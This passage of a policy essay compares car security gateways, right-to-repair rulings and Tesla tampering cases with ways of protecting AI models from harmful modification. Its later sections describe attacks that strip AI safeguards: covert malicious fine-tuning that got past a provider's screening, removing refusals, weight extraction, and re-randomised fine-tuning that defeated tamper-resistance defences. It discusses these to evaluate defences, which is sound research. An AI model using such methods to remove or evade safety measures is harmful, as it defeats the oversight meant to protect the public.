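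The Car-Pass approach fits much better when one organisation supplies a model to another. Suppose a hospital buys an AI service from a company that claims to use a particular open-weight model with its safeguards intact. To check this claim, the hospital can make payment conditional on regular tests by an independent laboratory. The laboratory could compare the service's answers with the named model's and repeat a set of safety tests after each update. If the service began to answer requests it had previously refused, the laboratory could detect the change by comparing the new results with earlier ones.

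## Security gateways and the right to repair

Most people who need access to a car's computers have a lawful reason. For example, a company that replaces a windscreen may have to recalibrate the driver-assistance camera behind it. Belron, the parent company of the windscreen repairer Carglass, points out that this requires access to the car's data. A lock that keeps out tuning firms can also keep out these repairers, or let the carmaker charge them for access.

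### What a gateway does

A mechanic connects a diagnostic tool to a car through a standard port. The tool sends requests, each starting with a code for the type of operation, such as reading faults, testing a part or loading new software. In older cars, the port often connects directly to the internal network. A security gateway is a unit between the port and the network that passes on only permitted requests. It typically lets any tool read fault codes but blocks commands that would change something unless the tool has credentials from the carmaker.

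Fiat Chrysler had a good reason to guard the port, because researchers had used it to attack the company's Jeep in 2016. *Sentenza della Corte (Ottava Sezione)* (2023), the Italian text of a Court of Justice of the European Union ruling against the company's subsidiary FCA Italy, describes the company's gateway. Before clearing a fault code or calibrating a part, mechanics, whether independent or authorised by FCA, had to register with FCA, buy a subscription, connect their diagnostic tool to FCA's server and log in personally.

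*Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) estimates what carmakers' software costs independent mechanics in the United States. About one in five of their repairs needs the software, and the mechanics surveyed spend an estimated 1.25 hours on each of those repairs buying it, downloading it, logging in and waiting. Nationally, that comes to 83 million hours a year, worth about $12 billion, or roughly $180 per repair. In the past year, 88% of the mechanics had turned away a job because they lacked the software.

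All three work for organisations that campaign for the right to repair, and mechanics with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Some of the delay would remain even without locks, because software takes time to download. But even a quarter of the estimate would be $3 billion a year, and people who have never tampered with a car would bear most of that cost.

### The case against FCA Italy

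Carglass and the German garage chain A.T.U. sued FCA Italy in Cologne over its conditions for diagnosis, repair and maintenance, but not over those for completely reprogramming an ECU. EU law requires carmakers to give independent businesses "unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory" access to diagnostic information. The Cologne court asked the EU's highest court whether a carmaker could still add its own conditions for security reasons.

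FCA relied on the requirements of UN Regulation 155. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence on 5 October 2023, because the regulation expressly leaves other laws on access to vehicles unaffected. The judges gave several further reasons:

- EU law lets a carmaker restrict repairers to reading data while the car is moving, which implies that they may do more when it is stationary.
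- The law already names the cases in which security can justify conditions, such as reprogramming an ECU.
- A carmaker that could set any conditions it liked could make access practically impossible and so weaken competition.
- Carmakers must make vehicles safe through design and construction, and not at the expense of independent businesses.

FCA therefore could not require registration or a connection to its server. It had argued that Italian officials certified the gateway's compliance with EU law and offered documents as proof, but the judges declined to reopen the proceedings to consider them. In May 2024 the Cologne court prohibited these conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cologne Regional Court decides* (2024), written by the claimants' lawyers.

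The judges interpreted the law on access and did not assess how much the gateway improved security. After their ruling, carmakers still had to protect the port but had little freedom to ask who was using it. *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways*, the law firm Noerr's advice to carmakers, reports that people thought the ruling banned any security measure that made access even slightly harder.

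### Access in grades

The European Commission acknowledged in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) that the law was incomplete. Since 23 June 2026, carmakers have been able to set stricter conditions for riskier operations. The table shows the strictest conditions a carmaker may normally set.

| Operation | Who must be identified | Connection to the carmaker's server | What the toolmaker records |
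|---|---|---|---|
| Read fault codes | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| Monitor a car automatically | The tool and its maker | Once | The car and the tool |
| Reset a service light or calibrate a camera | Also the repair business | Usually once | Also each command and its time |
| Change a lasting setting, such as a customer preference | Also the repair business | Throughout the job | Also each command and its time |
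| Reprogram an ECU | Also the employee, with some exceptions | Throughout the job | Also the car's software versions before and after |

Suppose a garage replaces a brake ECU and has to load software onto it. The diagnostic tool's maker has already checked the identities of the garage and the mechanic, or accepted a certificate from an independent body. It sends the carmaker pseudonyms instead of their names, because the carmaker's own dealers compete with the garage. The carmaker issues credentials, which it may limit to this car and to 24 hours. The mechanic then loads the carmaker's software while the tool stays online and records the result.

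If the brakes later fail, the carmaker can ask the toolmaker for the record of the job. It can also ask for the names of those involved, but only for a liability claim or a tampering investigation. The toolmaker must tell the garage that it has handed over the information.

To make changes to a car, a business must do genuine work in the car trade and have liability insurance of at least €1 million for injuries and €500,000 for property damage. The carmaker can't add other criteria, charge for access through the port, or restrict independent garages more than its own dealers.

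A carmaker that reasonably suspects serious misuse can have access suspended for a tool, business or employee, but must notify the approval authority at the same time. The authority has 10 days to review the suspension and have access restored if the carmaker's reasons are plainly inadequate. This is much better than no review, but 10 days without access could still hurt a small garage that specialises in one brand.

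The compromise helps professional repairers far more than private owners. An owner without a business in the car trade can read fault codes, but the carmaker may refuse to let them do much more. The regulation also lets an independent garage install the carmaker's original software, but it doesn't give anyone a right to install a different version.

It is too early to know how well the system works. Carmakers have until 23 December 2026 to start giving toolmakers the software or information they need for reprogramming, and until June 2028 for operations that involve software updates. EGEA (2026), the association of garage equipment makers, welcomes the regulation as a step towards balance but expects its success to depend on implementation. Noerr expects carmakers and repairers to keep fighting in court, now over whether a particular gateway exceeds the permitted conditions.

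Carmakers and independent repairers may be closer to agreement than their lawsuits suggest. After the 2023 ruling, AFCAR, an alliance of independent repair trade groups, accepted that carmakers could protect security-critical functions if legitimate businesses kept effective access. But identification and logs only deter people who go through the gateway, because a tuning firm that finds a way around it leaves no record.

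### The dispute in Massachusetts

Massachusetts took a different approach in 2020, when 74% of voters approved a law on access to vehicle data, according to Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law*. Under the law, access to a car's diagnostic system must "not require any authorization" by the manufacturer. Cars that transmit data wirelessly must also have a standard, open platform. The law firm Nelson Mullins explains that owners must be able to get mechanical data from the platform through a mobile app and share access with a garage they choose.

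The carmakers' trade association sued, arguing that federal safety law overrides the state's. The association's best argument, set out in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026), is that the state allows access controls only through one system shared by all manufacturers. Since no such system exists, carmakers can't lawfully control access at all. The state replied that carmakers could switch off the wireless systems in cars sold there, as two manufacturers had done. That would satisfy the law but remove a feature that NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, considers important to safety.

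In February 2025 a federal judge interpreted the state law narrowly, found no clear conflict with federal law and dismissed the case (Law360, *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*). The carmakers' association responded that the decision would create "potential security risks" for customers (WBUR, 2025). When the appeal court heard the case a year later, one judge was "troubled" by the prospect that carmakers would have to switch off their wireless systems. The court suggested mediation to find a technical solution, but the state's attorney general refused, partly because the office had no power to amend the law. The court had still not ruled by 24 August 2026 (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*).

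A similar law in Maine now gives carmakers until September 2027 to provide standardised access, and they are challenging that law too. In Congress, a committee removed the provisions on wireless data from a national repair bill in May 2026. The remaining provisions would mainly turn the industry's existing voluntary agreements into law.

Repairers have the stronger argument about who should control access. A carmaker that sells repairs through its dealers shouldn't also decide, without supervision, which competitors may work on its cars. But the carmakers are right that an open port is dangerous, and Secure Repairs goes too far in calling their warnings about cyber risks "empty arguments". The EU's system addresses both concerns fairly well, and something like it could be the technical solution the appeal court wanted.

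Security researchers have a separate reason to oppose strict locks. Outsiders found the flaws in the Jeep and the Tesla, but a university laboratory might not meet access conditions that are sensible for a garage, such as having insurance and a genuine business in the car trade.

### Copyright and the right to modify

American copyright law also generally prohibits people from breaking digital locks on software, even in products they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and one has covered vehicles since 2015. The current version, which runs until October 2027, lets owners bypass locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a vehicle. Another exemption covers good-faith security research.

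The vehicle exemption doesn't excuse breaking other laws, so it gives no right to remove emission controls. It also doesn't legalise the sale of tools for breaking locks, so an owner may be allowed to bypass a lock but have no lawful way to buy the tools to do it.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a similar exemption for repairing medical devices against a challenge from two industry groups, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. The case did not concern cars, but the court's acceptance of repair as fair use should make the vehicle exemption easier to defend.

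### Lawful changes to AI models

People also have many lawful reasons to modify an AI model. A university might fine-tune one on Icelandic texts because the original handles the language badly, and a law firm might train one on its own contracts. A clinic may want to adapt a model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. Safety researchers sometimes remove a model's refusals to find out which dangerous abilities it still has. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release enabled independent safety research on a system close to the frontier.

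A gateway can treat car repairs differently because reading a fault code and loading brake software are different commands. Fine-tuning has only one basic operation, which the computer repeats many times. In its simplest form it is

*w*′ = *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*, *D*)

Here *w* is the current weights and *D* is the training examples. *L* measures how far the model's output is from those examples, and ∇*L* is the rate at which *L* changes with each weight. The computer moves every weight a small step, of size *η*, in the direction that reduces *L*, which gives the new weights, *w*′. The computer does the same kind of arithmetic whether *D* contains Icelandic poetry or instructions for making a poison.

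A lock on harmful fine-tuning therefore has to check the training examples or the resulting model. Examples can be ambiguous. A bank that wants a model to recognise fraud needs thousands of fraudulent messages, and a criminal could use almost the same collection to train a model to write such messages. Harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals, so even screening out every harmful example wouldn't be enough.

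Cars have another advantage over AI models at the strictest grade of access. The carmaker knows in advance which software belongs in the brake ECU and can sign it, whereas nobody can sign the correct Icelandic version of a model before someone has trained it. A developer could instead try to make its model resist all further training, but that would obstruct universities and banks as well as criminals.

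### Vetted access and its critics

Some proposals would control who can modify a model and how. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses and adjusts its safeguards before publishing the weights. They also list "know your customer" checks, which verify who is using a model.

A provider could combine these into grades of access like the EU's. Anyone could chat with a hosted model, and identified customers could fine-tune it on the provider's servers after the provider checked their data. Vetted researchers could use a version that doesn't refuse requests, also on the provider's servers. The provider would log each training job, test the resulting model and suspend customers who misused the service.

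These controls work only while the provider keeps the weights. Giving someone the file is like giving a mechanic permanent credentials that nobody can cancel. Vetting recipients helps if there are few, but the risk of a leak grows quickly with their number. If a developer sends the weights to *n* laboratories, and each independently has a probability *p* of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this is about 10% for 10 laboratories and 87% for 200.

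The main objection to vetted access is that it concentrates control. Casper and colleagues consider the lack of central control essential to the benefits of open-weight models, because it spreads power and lets more people do research. A developer that chooses who may study its model could turn away a competitor or a critic, much as a carmaker could use a gateway to shut out independent garages.

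Some of the EU's protections for garages would help here. An independent body could verify researchers under published criteria, and an authority could quickly review any refusal or suspension. Pseudonyms would be less useful, because a provider that checks the training data may identify the customer from it. The clinic couldn't use the service without sending its patient records to the provider. A volunteer who adapts models to a rare language might fail a test designed for companies and universities, just as a private car owner doesn't qualify as a repair business.

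Vetting also takes up honest users' time, as it does in garages, so it makes most sense for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. For a model that can't, the case for letting the clinic and the volunteer download the weights is much stronger. Before release, a developer would have to test whether the model could give such help, both as released and after fine-tuning.

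## Protected hardware in the owner's hands

A gateway protects the diagnostic port, but an owner can take the dashboard apart and work on the computer behind it, unobserved and for as long as they like. Carmakers use secure boot and hardware security modules partly to resist such tampering. These protections sometimes fail, and the consequences then depend largely on whether the carmaker still has access to the car.

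### A Tesla's infotainment computer

Tesla sells some features after a car leaves the factory. The parts for heated rear seats may already be in the car, and software turns them on once the owner pays. In 2023 a team from Germany, including three students at Technische Universität Berlin, showed that an owner could turn on the heated seats without paying the $300 fee, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Jailbreak Tesla Model 3, Unlock Free Heated Rear Seats*. Team member Christian Werling said, "we're actually the insider, we own the car."

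*Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (2023) summarizes a team's attack on the computer that runs a Tesla's screen. The computer uses secure boot, whose chain of checks begins in a protected part of the main processor. With physical access and inexpensive equipment, the team defeated that part and could then run any software on the computer. The summary reports that the team's changes survived restarts and Tesla's updates.

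The attack also gave access to the owner's contacts, call logs, past locations, Wi-Fi passwords and email accounts, all of which a thief could use. The team also extracted the secret, hardware-bound key that identifies the car to Tesla's servers. With that key, someone could move the car's identity to a replacement computer without Tesla's help, which would make some repairs easier.

The researchers called the attack "unpatchable", and InsideEVs reports that Tesla's only defence is to replace the hardware. Nobody can rewrite the first program in a secure boot chain, so even the manufacturer can't fix a weakness in it. Tesla could still respond through its own servers, for example by rejecting the key of a car it knew had been hacked.

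Each car has its own key, so someone who extracts one key can impersonate only that car. An attacker has to get physical access to each car separately.

### Driver assistance without approval

Some owners have got around a restriction without breaking into the protected computer. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance package that steers and brakes but needs the driver's constant supervision. Many countries had not approved it in early 2026, but Tesla builds the same computer into every car and uses a regional software lock to keep FSD off, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* describes a trade in devices, costing about €500 each, that connect to the car's internal network and turn FSD on.

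An owner who did this in Europe may have run software that drove differently from the version authorities later accepted. The US version has a mode that sometimes drives far above the speed limit. In October 2026 Germany supported EU-wide approval of FSD after it and Tesla agreed that the car could exceed the limit by at most 10% (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). By then FSD was available in eight European countries. Tesla also renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because Germany considered the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

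South Korea allows Full Self-Driving (FSD) only in Teslas built in the United States, which a trade agreement exempts from some Korean certification. In April 2026, 4,292 of the country's 180,684 Teslas (2.4%) were eligible, according to The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'*, puts the share in November at 20%.

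Owners of the other cars had a strong financial reason to tamper. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering, told The Investor that a US-built Tesla costs roughly 20 million won more than a Chinese-built one, and that FSD costs another 8 to 9 million. Getting the function lawfully could therefore raise the price by as much as 29 million won (about $20,000). The maximum fine for an unauthorised modification is 20 million won, although a court can impose up to two years in prison instead.

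### Tesla's response

By the end of March 2026, Tesla Korea had reported the weakness to the transport ministry as a cybersecurity threat, according to Digital Today. Tesla searched its cars' logs for signs of the devices and turned FSD off remotely in Europe, China, South Korea and Turkey, Electrek reports. Tesla notified owners through a message in their cars that the vehicle had detected "an unauthorized third-party device", according to Carscoops. In China, Tesla permanently banned owners from using FSD, including some who had paid for it. It also warned owners by email that they would be liable for any accident and that it might refuse warranty repairs.

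*Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports the Korean ministry's explanation that Tesla disabled the function under its cybersecurity management system (CSMS). UN Regulation 155 requires the same kind of system, so the case is a practical example of the regulation's monitoring duty being used against owners as well as outside attackers.

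Accounts differ on how well the response worked. The ministry said that attempts fell sharply in April, but industry officials told The Investor that Tesla's blocking updates had limited effect. Both may be right, because the official count of 85 attempts by 28 April includes only detected attempts. Tom's Hardware reports that suspects exchanged tips on concealing the activation logs, so some of the apparent fall may be due to better concealment.

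In October, Seoul police referred 80 people to prosecutors and seized 21 devices, according to Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026). Some of the 80 had bought a device abroad, and others had built one from open-source code. Prosecution was evidently still necessary despite remote blocking.

### Why Tesla could still act

The devices defeated the regional lock, but the cars kept sending data to Tesla. Tesla explains in its Model S manual that the car periodically sends the company information, and that software updates and remote control may use the same link. Each car also has its own identity, so Tesla could match a suspicious log to one car and change only that car's settings. The owner could cut the connection, but would then lose updates and the phone app.

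The authorities depend on the manufacturer for much of this evidence. Korean privacy law restricts their access to data from individual vehicles, according to The Investor, although Tesla's manual allows the company to give police data on official request. Tesla therefore sees the tampering first and has some choice about which kinds to pursue.

Electrek accuses Tesla of enforcing its rules inconsistently. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, shared videos by an FSD promoter who, according to Electrek, evidently used a device to suppress the car's reminders to pay attention. Electrek considers suppressing them arguably more dangerous than turning on FSD in an unapproved country. A manufacturer has a commercial interest in how people see its product, which is a good reason not to leave enforcement entirely to it.

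### Mistakes and appeals

A manufacturer that can disable a function remotely can also disable too much. Hernas describes an example in his open complaint to Tesla, *Tesla remotely disabled the €6,200 FSD feature I had used for months*. He says an update on 8 April 2026 removed the whole package, which he had bought for €6,200 plus tax, from his Model Y. The loss included the recognition of traffic lights and stop signs, which he had used around Europe for months. Two service centres confirmed that the car was under warranty but refused to restore the features. He adds that FSD has since become legal where the car is registered, but Tesla still blocks it.

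This is only Hernas's side of the story, and he admits that one of his devices switched on FSD where Tesla had not enabled it. Tesla was probably right that he had tampered with the car. But if his account is accurate, Tesla also removed functions it had already enabled in his car and kept them off after he removed the devices, which safety alone doesn't seem to require.

Tesla may have begun lifting some bans, according to *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026), an August article from BASENOR, a seller of car accessories. The article relied on one post on X, and Tesla had made no statement.

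In an earlier case, the buyer hadn't modified anything. Tesla sold a used Model S to a dealer at auction in November 2019 with driver-assistance options worth $8,000, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice* (2020). Three days later, a remote audit marked the options for removal. The dealer resold the car, the options disappeared, and Tesla told the new owner he had not paid for them. Tesla later apologised, restored the options and blamed a miscommunication, according to *Tesla autopilot used model s owner restored assistance features*. By then the press had reported the case, and an owner whose complaint gets no publicity might wait much longer.

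If a garage is suspended, the EU's new access rules let an authority review the decision within 10 days. Owners who lose a function could have a similar procedure. The manufacturer could switch off a dangerous function immediately, but it would have to show the owner its evidence, leave unrelated functions alone and, if it had made a mistake, accept an outside body's decision.

### Cars kept offline

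A car that never connects can't receive an order to disable a function. One solution is to make permission to use the function expire. For example, the manufacturer's server could send the car a signed permission that lasts 30 days, which the car renews whenever it has a connection. If the manufacturer stops renewing the permission, the function stops working within 30 days, even if the owner keeps the car offline.

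A shorter period would end misuse sooner but would also penalise an honest owner who spends a few weeks somewhere without mobile coverage. This method suits only functions that a driver can do without, such as driver assistance, because losing the brakes would be far more dangerous than most tampering.

The method also relies on hardware that the owner can't alter. If an owner can run their own software on the computer that checks the date, they can remove the check or set back the clock.

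### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

A hosted AI model has no offline mode, so its provider has more control over it than Tesla has over its cars. The provider keeps that control when a customer fine-tunes the model, because the customer only uploads training examples and the provider does the training. The provider can then test whether the resulting model still refuses dangerous requests.

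Several companies have sold fine-tuning in this form. OpenAI, for example, screened customers' data when it introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. But in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4 on data in which each example looked harmless. The resulting model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and the attack evaded both inspection of the data and safety tests of the model.

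After such a failure, the provider still has the weights and can keep a record of who ordered the training. It can withdraw the model once it discovers the problem, much as Tesla disabled FSD after the regional lock failed. It can't take back answers the customer has already received, which may include dangerous instructions or material for training another model.

This arrangement requires a lot of trust in the provider. Customers have to trust it with their data and rely on it not to cancel their model by mistake. The public has to rely on it to look for misuse and to protect the original weights from thieves.

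### Encrypted weights on a customer's computer

A clinic that can't send patient records to a provider might run the model in its own building, without being able to read the weights. Confidential computing makes this possible by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere outside a protected processor.

The clinic's server stores the encrypted file. When the server starts, the processor calculates a hash of the program it is about to run and signs the result with a key that the chipmaker built in. The developer's server checks the signature and confirms that the developer has approved this program. It then sends the decryption key in a form that only this processor can use. The processor decrypts the weights internally and runs the model.

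The approved program determines what the clinic can do. It might answer questions but have no function for exporting or fine-tuning the weights. It could also include a filter, which the clinic couldn't switch off without changing the program's hash. If the hash changed, the developer's server would withhold the key. Confidential computing can thus preserve a safeguard that would be trivial to remove from an open-weight model.

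The developer can also make the server request the key again at every start or after a fixed number of days. This works like expiring permission in a car but is less dangerous, because the clinic can usually manage without the model for a while.

Large cloud companies already rent out computers with this protection. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on Nvidia hardware in customers' own data centres, with confidential computing to protect the weights and the customers' data. Companies have adopted the technology mainly to protect trade secrets and privacy, so its commercial success is weak evidence that it would stop a determined customer from fine-tuning a model to cause harm.

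The developer has to trust the chipmaker, because a stolen signing key could make an ordinary computer look like a protected one. It also has to trust the approved program, since a bug that leaked the weights would defeat the encryption. Finally, it has to trust whoever can touch the machine. Researchers have published physical attacks on such processors from Intel and AMD, and both companies treat such attacks as outside what the technology is designed to stop. The risk is moderate in a cloud company's guarded building, but much greater if the customer wants the weights and can open the server in private, as the German team could with the Tesla's computer.

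### Models locked to approved chips

Some researchers propose a similar lock for models that anyone may download. The developer would encrypt or alter the weights so that the model gave useful answers only on a chip containing a particular secret.

With this lock, an ordinary computer couldn't run the model because it would lack the secret, but it could still run any other model its owner liked. A signature check, by contrast, would require every computer to refuse unsigned models.

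Phones already have a limited form of this protection. Since 2020 Apple has let app makers encrypt the models in their iPhone apps, and the phone decrypts them only in memory. For large language models, this kind of protection exists mainly in research prototypes and policy proposals.

The proposal requires every approved chip to resist tampering by its owner for as long as the model remains dangerous. If researchers found a permanent flaw, like the one in Tesla's computer, the developer could withhold future models from the affected chips but couldn't protect the models people had already downloaded to them.

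Someone would also have to decide which chips to approve, and a large chipmaker with that power could exclude its rivals. Universities would lose much of what they value in open-weight models, because they could study or adapt a locked model only in the ways its approved program permitted. And the lock would achieve little if another developer published an equally capable model without one.

### One key and one copy of the weights

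The weights have a further disadvantage compared with the key in a car. Suppose 100,000 cars and 100,000 computers have equally good protection, and ten owners in each group defeat it. The ten car owners get heated seats without paying, and the other 99,990 cars are unaffected. But if one of the ten computer owners publishes the decrypted weights, anyone with enough ordinary computing power can run and fine-tune the model, even though the protection on the other 99,990 computers still works.

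Giving each computer its own key doesn't solve this, because every key decrypts the same weights. A developer could make tiny, distinct changes to each copy to trace a leak to a particular customer. That might deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it wouldn't recover the weights.

An attacker could also gain much more from a model than from a car. If defeating the protection took $5,000 worth of work on each car, hardly anyone would do it for $300 seats. A criminal group or a government that wanted the weights of a leading model could easily afford $5,000, and would have to succeed only once. Protection adequate for a car may therefore be far too weak for a model, even if both use the same kind of chip.

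A developer can reduce the risk of extraction by keeping the weights on a few machines in guarded buildings rather than in every customer's office. Once someone has extracted the weights, the only protection left is what was trained into them.

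## Training open-weight models to resist harmful fine-tuning

The developer of an open-weight model can try to train it so that later fine-tuning doesn't easily make it dangerous. Researchers have tried adding this resistance to finished models, but independent tests have found it much weaker than they first reported. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better so far, but it protects against fewer kinds of harm.

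### The cost of restoring an ability

A safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Suppose a developer releases a model with weights *w*. Let *C*(*w*) be the lowest cost at which anyone could restore a particular harmful ability while keeping the model useful, and let *B* be an attacker's budget. The safeguard stops that attacker if

*C*(*w*) > *B*

The model must also keep its ordinary abilities. A file of random numbers would satisfy the inequality perfectly, but nobody would want it.

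*C* is the cost of the cheapest attack method, so a defence that stops 25 of 26 attacks is only as strong as its resistance to the remaining one. It includes the cost of computing, training examples and skilled work. *C* also has a ceiling, because attackers won't pay more to modify a model than to train a similar one or download another that already has the ability they want.

Researchers usually measure resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. Each step is one update to the weights, based on a small batch of examples. Steps are easy to count, but the count leaves out the skilled work of engineering an attack. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that if an AI model can help with that engineering, attackers have less of it to do themselves, so the safeguard has to make other parts of the attack harder.

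### Why a downloaded model has no lock

An ordinary computer has no equivalent of secure boot for AI models. To run a model, the computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. The user can read or change any number at any stage, and can rewrite the program that does the arithmetic.

The user can also retry a failed attack on a model as often as the budget allows, by going back to the original file and changing something. Each failure uses up only time and electricity, whereas someone who attacks a car's computer may ruin it and have to buy another.

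The resistance therefore has to come from the weights. A developer can look for starting weights from which many steps of fine-tuning improve the model very little on a dangerous subject but still improve it normally on others.

### Simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method of this kind called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and trained it to scramble its internal representations of a dangerous subject. They then repeated four steps 750 times:

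1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the dangerous subject, as an attacker would.
2. Measure at several points how much of the knowledge the copy has recovered.
3. Calculate a small change to the original weights that would have made the attack less successful.
4. Combine this with a change that preserves ordinary abilities, update the original model and discard the copy.

In plain notation, TAR looks for the weights *w* that minimise

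*λ*₁ × average of *R*(*a*(*w*)) + *λ*₂ × *K*(*w*)

Here *a*(*w*) denotes the weights after a simulated attack *a*, and the average covers many such attacks. *R* measures how far the attack succeeded, and *K* measures the damage to ordinary abilities. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between *R* and *K*, and for biology the researchers made *λ*₁ four times *λ*₂.

The choice of *R* mattered a great deal. Training the model to maximise the attacker's error taught it to produce a large error in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Training it so that the attacked copy stayed as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better.

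Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) reported their final results in the version of their paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used multiple-choice questions on three subjects as a stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the model in biology and 24 in each of the other two subjects. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

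| Subject | No safeguard | Best other method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Ordinary questions, without TAR | Ordinary questions, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On average, TAR did far better than the other methods. But an attacker can choose the best attack, and four of the 26 attacks in biology brought accuracy back to 60% or more. TAR also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large disadvantage for a developer whose competitors don't use it.

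TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time with the TAR model and 73% of the time with the ordinary model.

People could still fine-tune the protected model for harmless purposes. Training on economics raised its accuracy in the subject by about five percentage points and restored hardly any of the dangerous knowledge. However, if a user's data includes material on the forbidden subject, the model may become much worse overall. An honest biologist could trigger the defence by accident, much as a faulty sensor can cut a truck's power even when its exhaust-fluid tank is full.

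### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The 2024 preprint reported that TAR had resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the 2025 version mentions only hundreds. An appendix to the later version attributes the change to a fault in a widely used software library. The researchers had intended to shuffle the training examples into a new random order for each test attack, but the fault overrode this setting, so the attacks used orders that had already occurred during TAR training. After the researchers corrected the problem, the resistance still held for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps it depended on the order of the examples.

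They also found that the data they had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of the material they wanted the model to forget. They cleaned the data and trained new models.

### Running the same attack again

Researchers from Princeton and Google had noticed the effect of the random order when they tested TAR independently. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025), they ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random order. For each attack, the best of the five runs raised accuracy in biology above 60%, close to the unprotected model's.

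They found the same weakness in RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into random noise. They repeated three versions of the attack, and in two of them the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

If an attack works one time in three, a researcher who tries it once will probably report that the defence held. An attacker who tries it five times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (2/3)⁵).

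These attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't contradict the corrected claim of 500 steps. But anyone who can run 500 steps can almost certainly run 1,000, so the corrected claim offers little reassurance.

Qi and colleagues also showed that the dangerous knowledge was still in both models. Each recovered much of the lost ability after fine-tuning on harmless data, which couldn't have taught it. In another test, an early TAR model scored close to 25% on the standard biology questions but more than 45% when the researchers put the questions in chat format and read its full answers. A later TAR model didn't have this weakness but was too cautious about ordinary biology.

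They recommend that developers limit their claims to the attacks they have tested, as makers of safes do. One common rating for safes means that an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools needs more than 15 minutes to get in. A tachograph's security certificate also specifies the attacker's skill. The claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is much vaguer because it leaves out the attacker's skill, tools and number of attempts.

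### Leaving dangerous material out

If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge rather than uncover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had filtered out dangerous biology.

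The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list and keeps the document if it contains fewer than two. Otherwise, a small AI model classifies it as one to keep or remove. A vaccination leaflet might contain two of the terms, but the second stage would probably keep it. The strictest version had no second stage, so it would have removed such a leaflet. It discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

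Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, outperforming models protected after training by more than a factor of ten. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is the best result so far, but 10,000 steps are cheaper than they sound. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of what the model saw in its original training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token, which gives

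6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

A single high-end AI chip could do this in roughly nine hours, at a rental cost of tens of dollars. Collecting the material and knowing what to do with it would probably cost the attacker more. Computing would also cost more for a larger model, but the experiment doesn't show whether filtering protects a much larger model equally well.

Filtering also has limits that more computing power wouldn't remove. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

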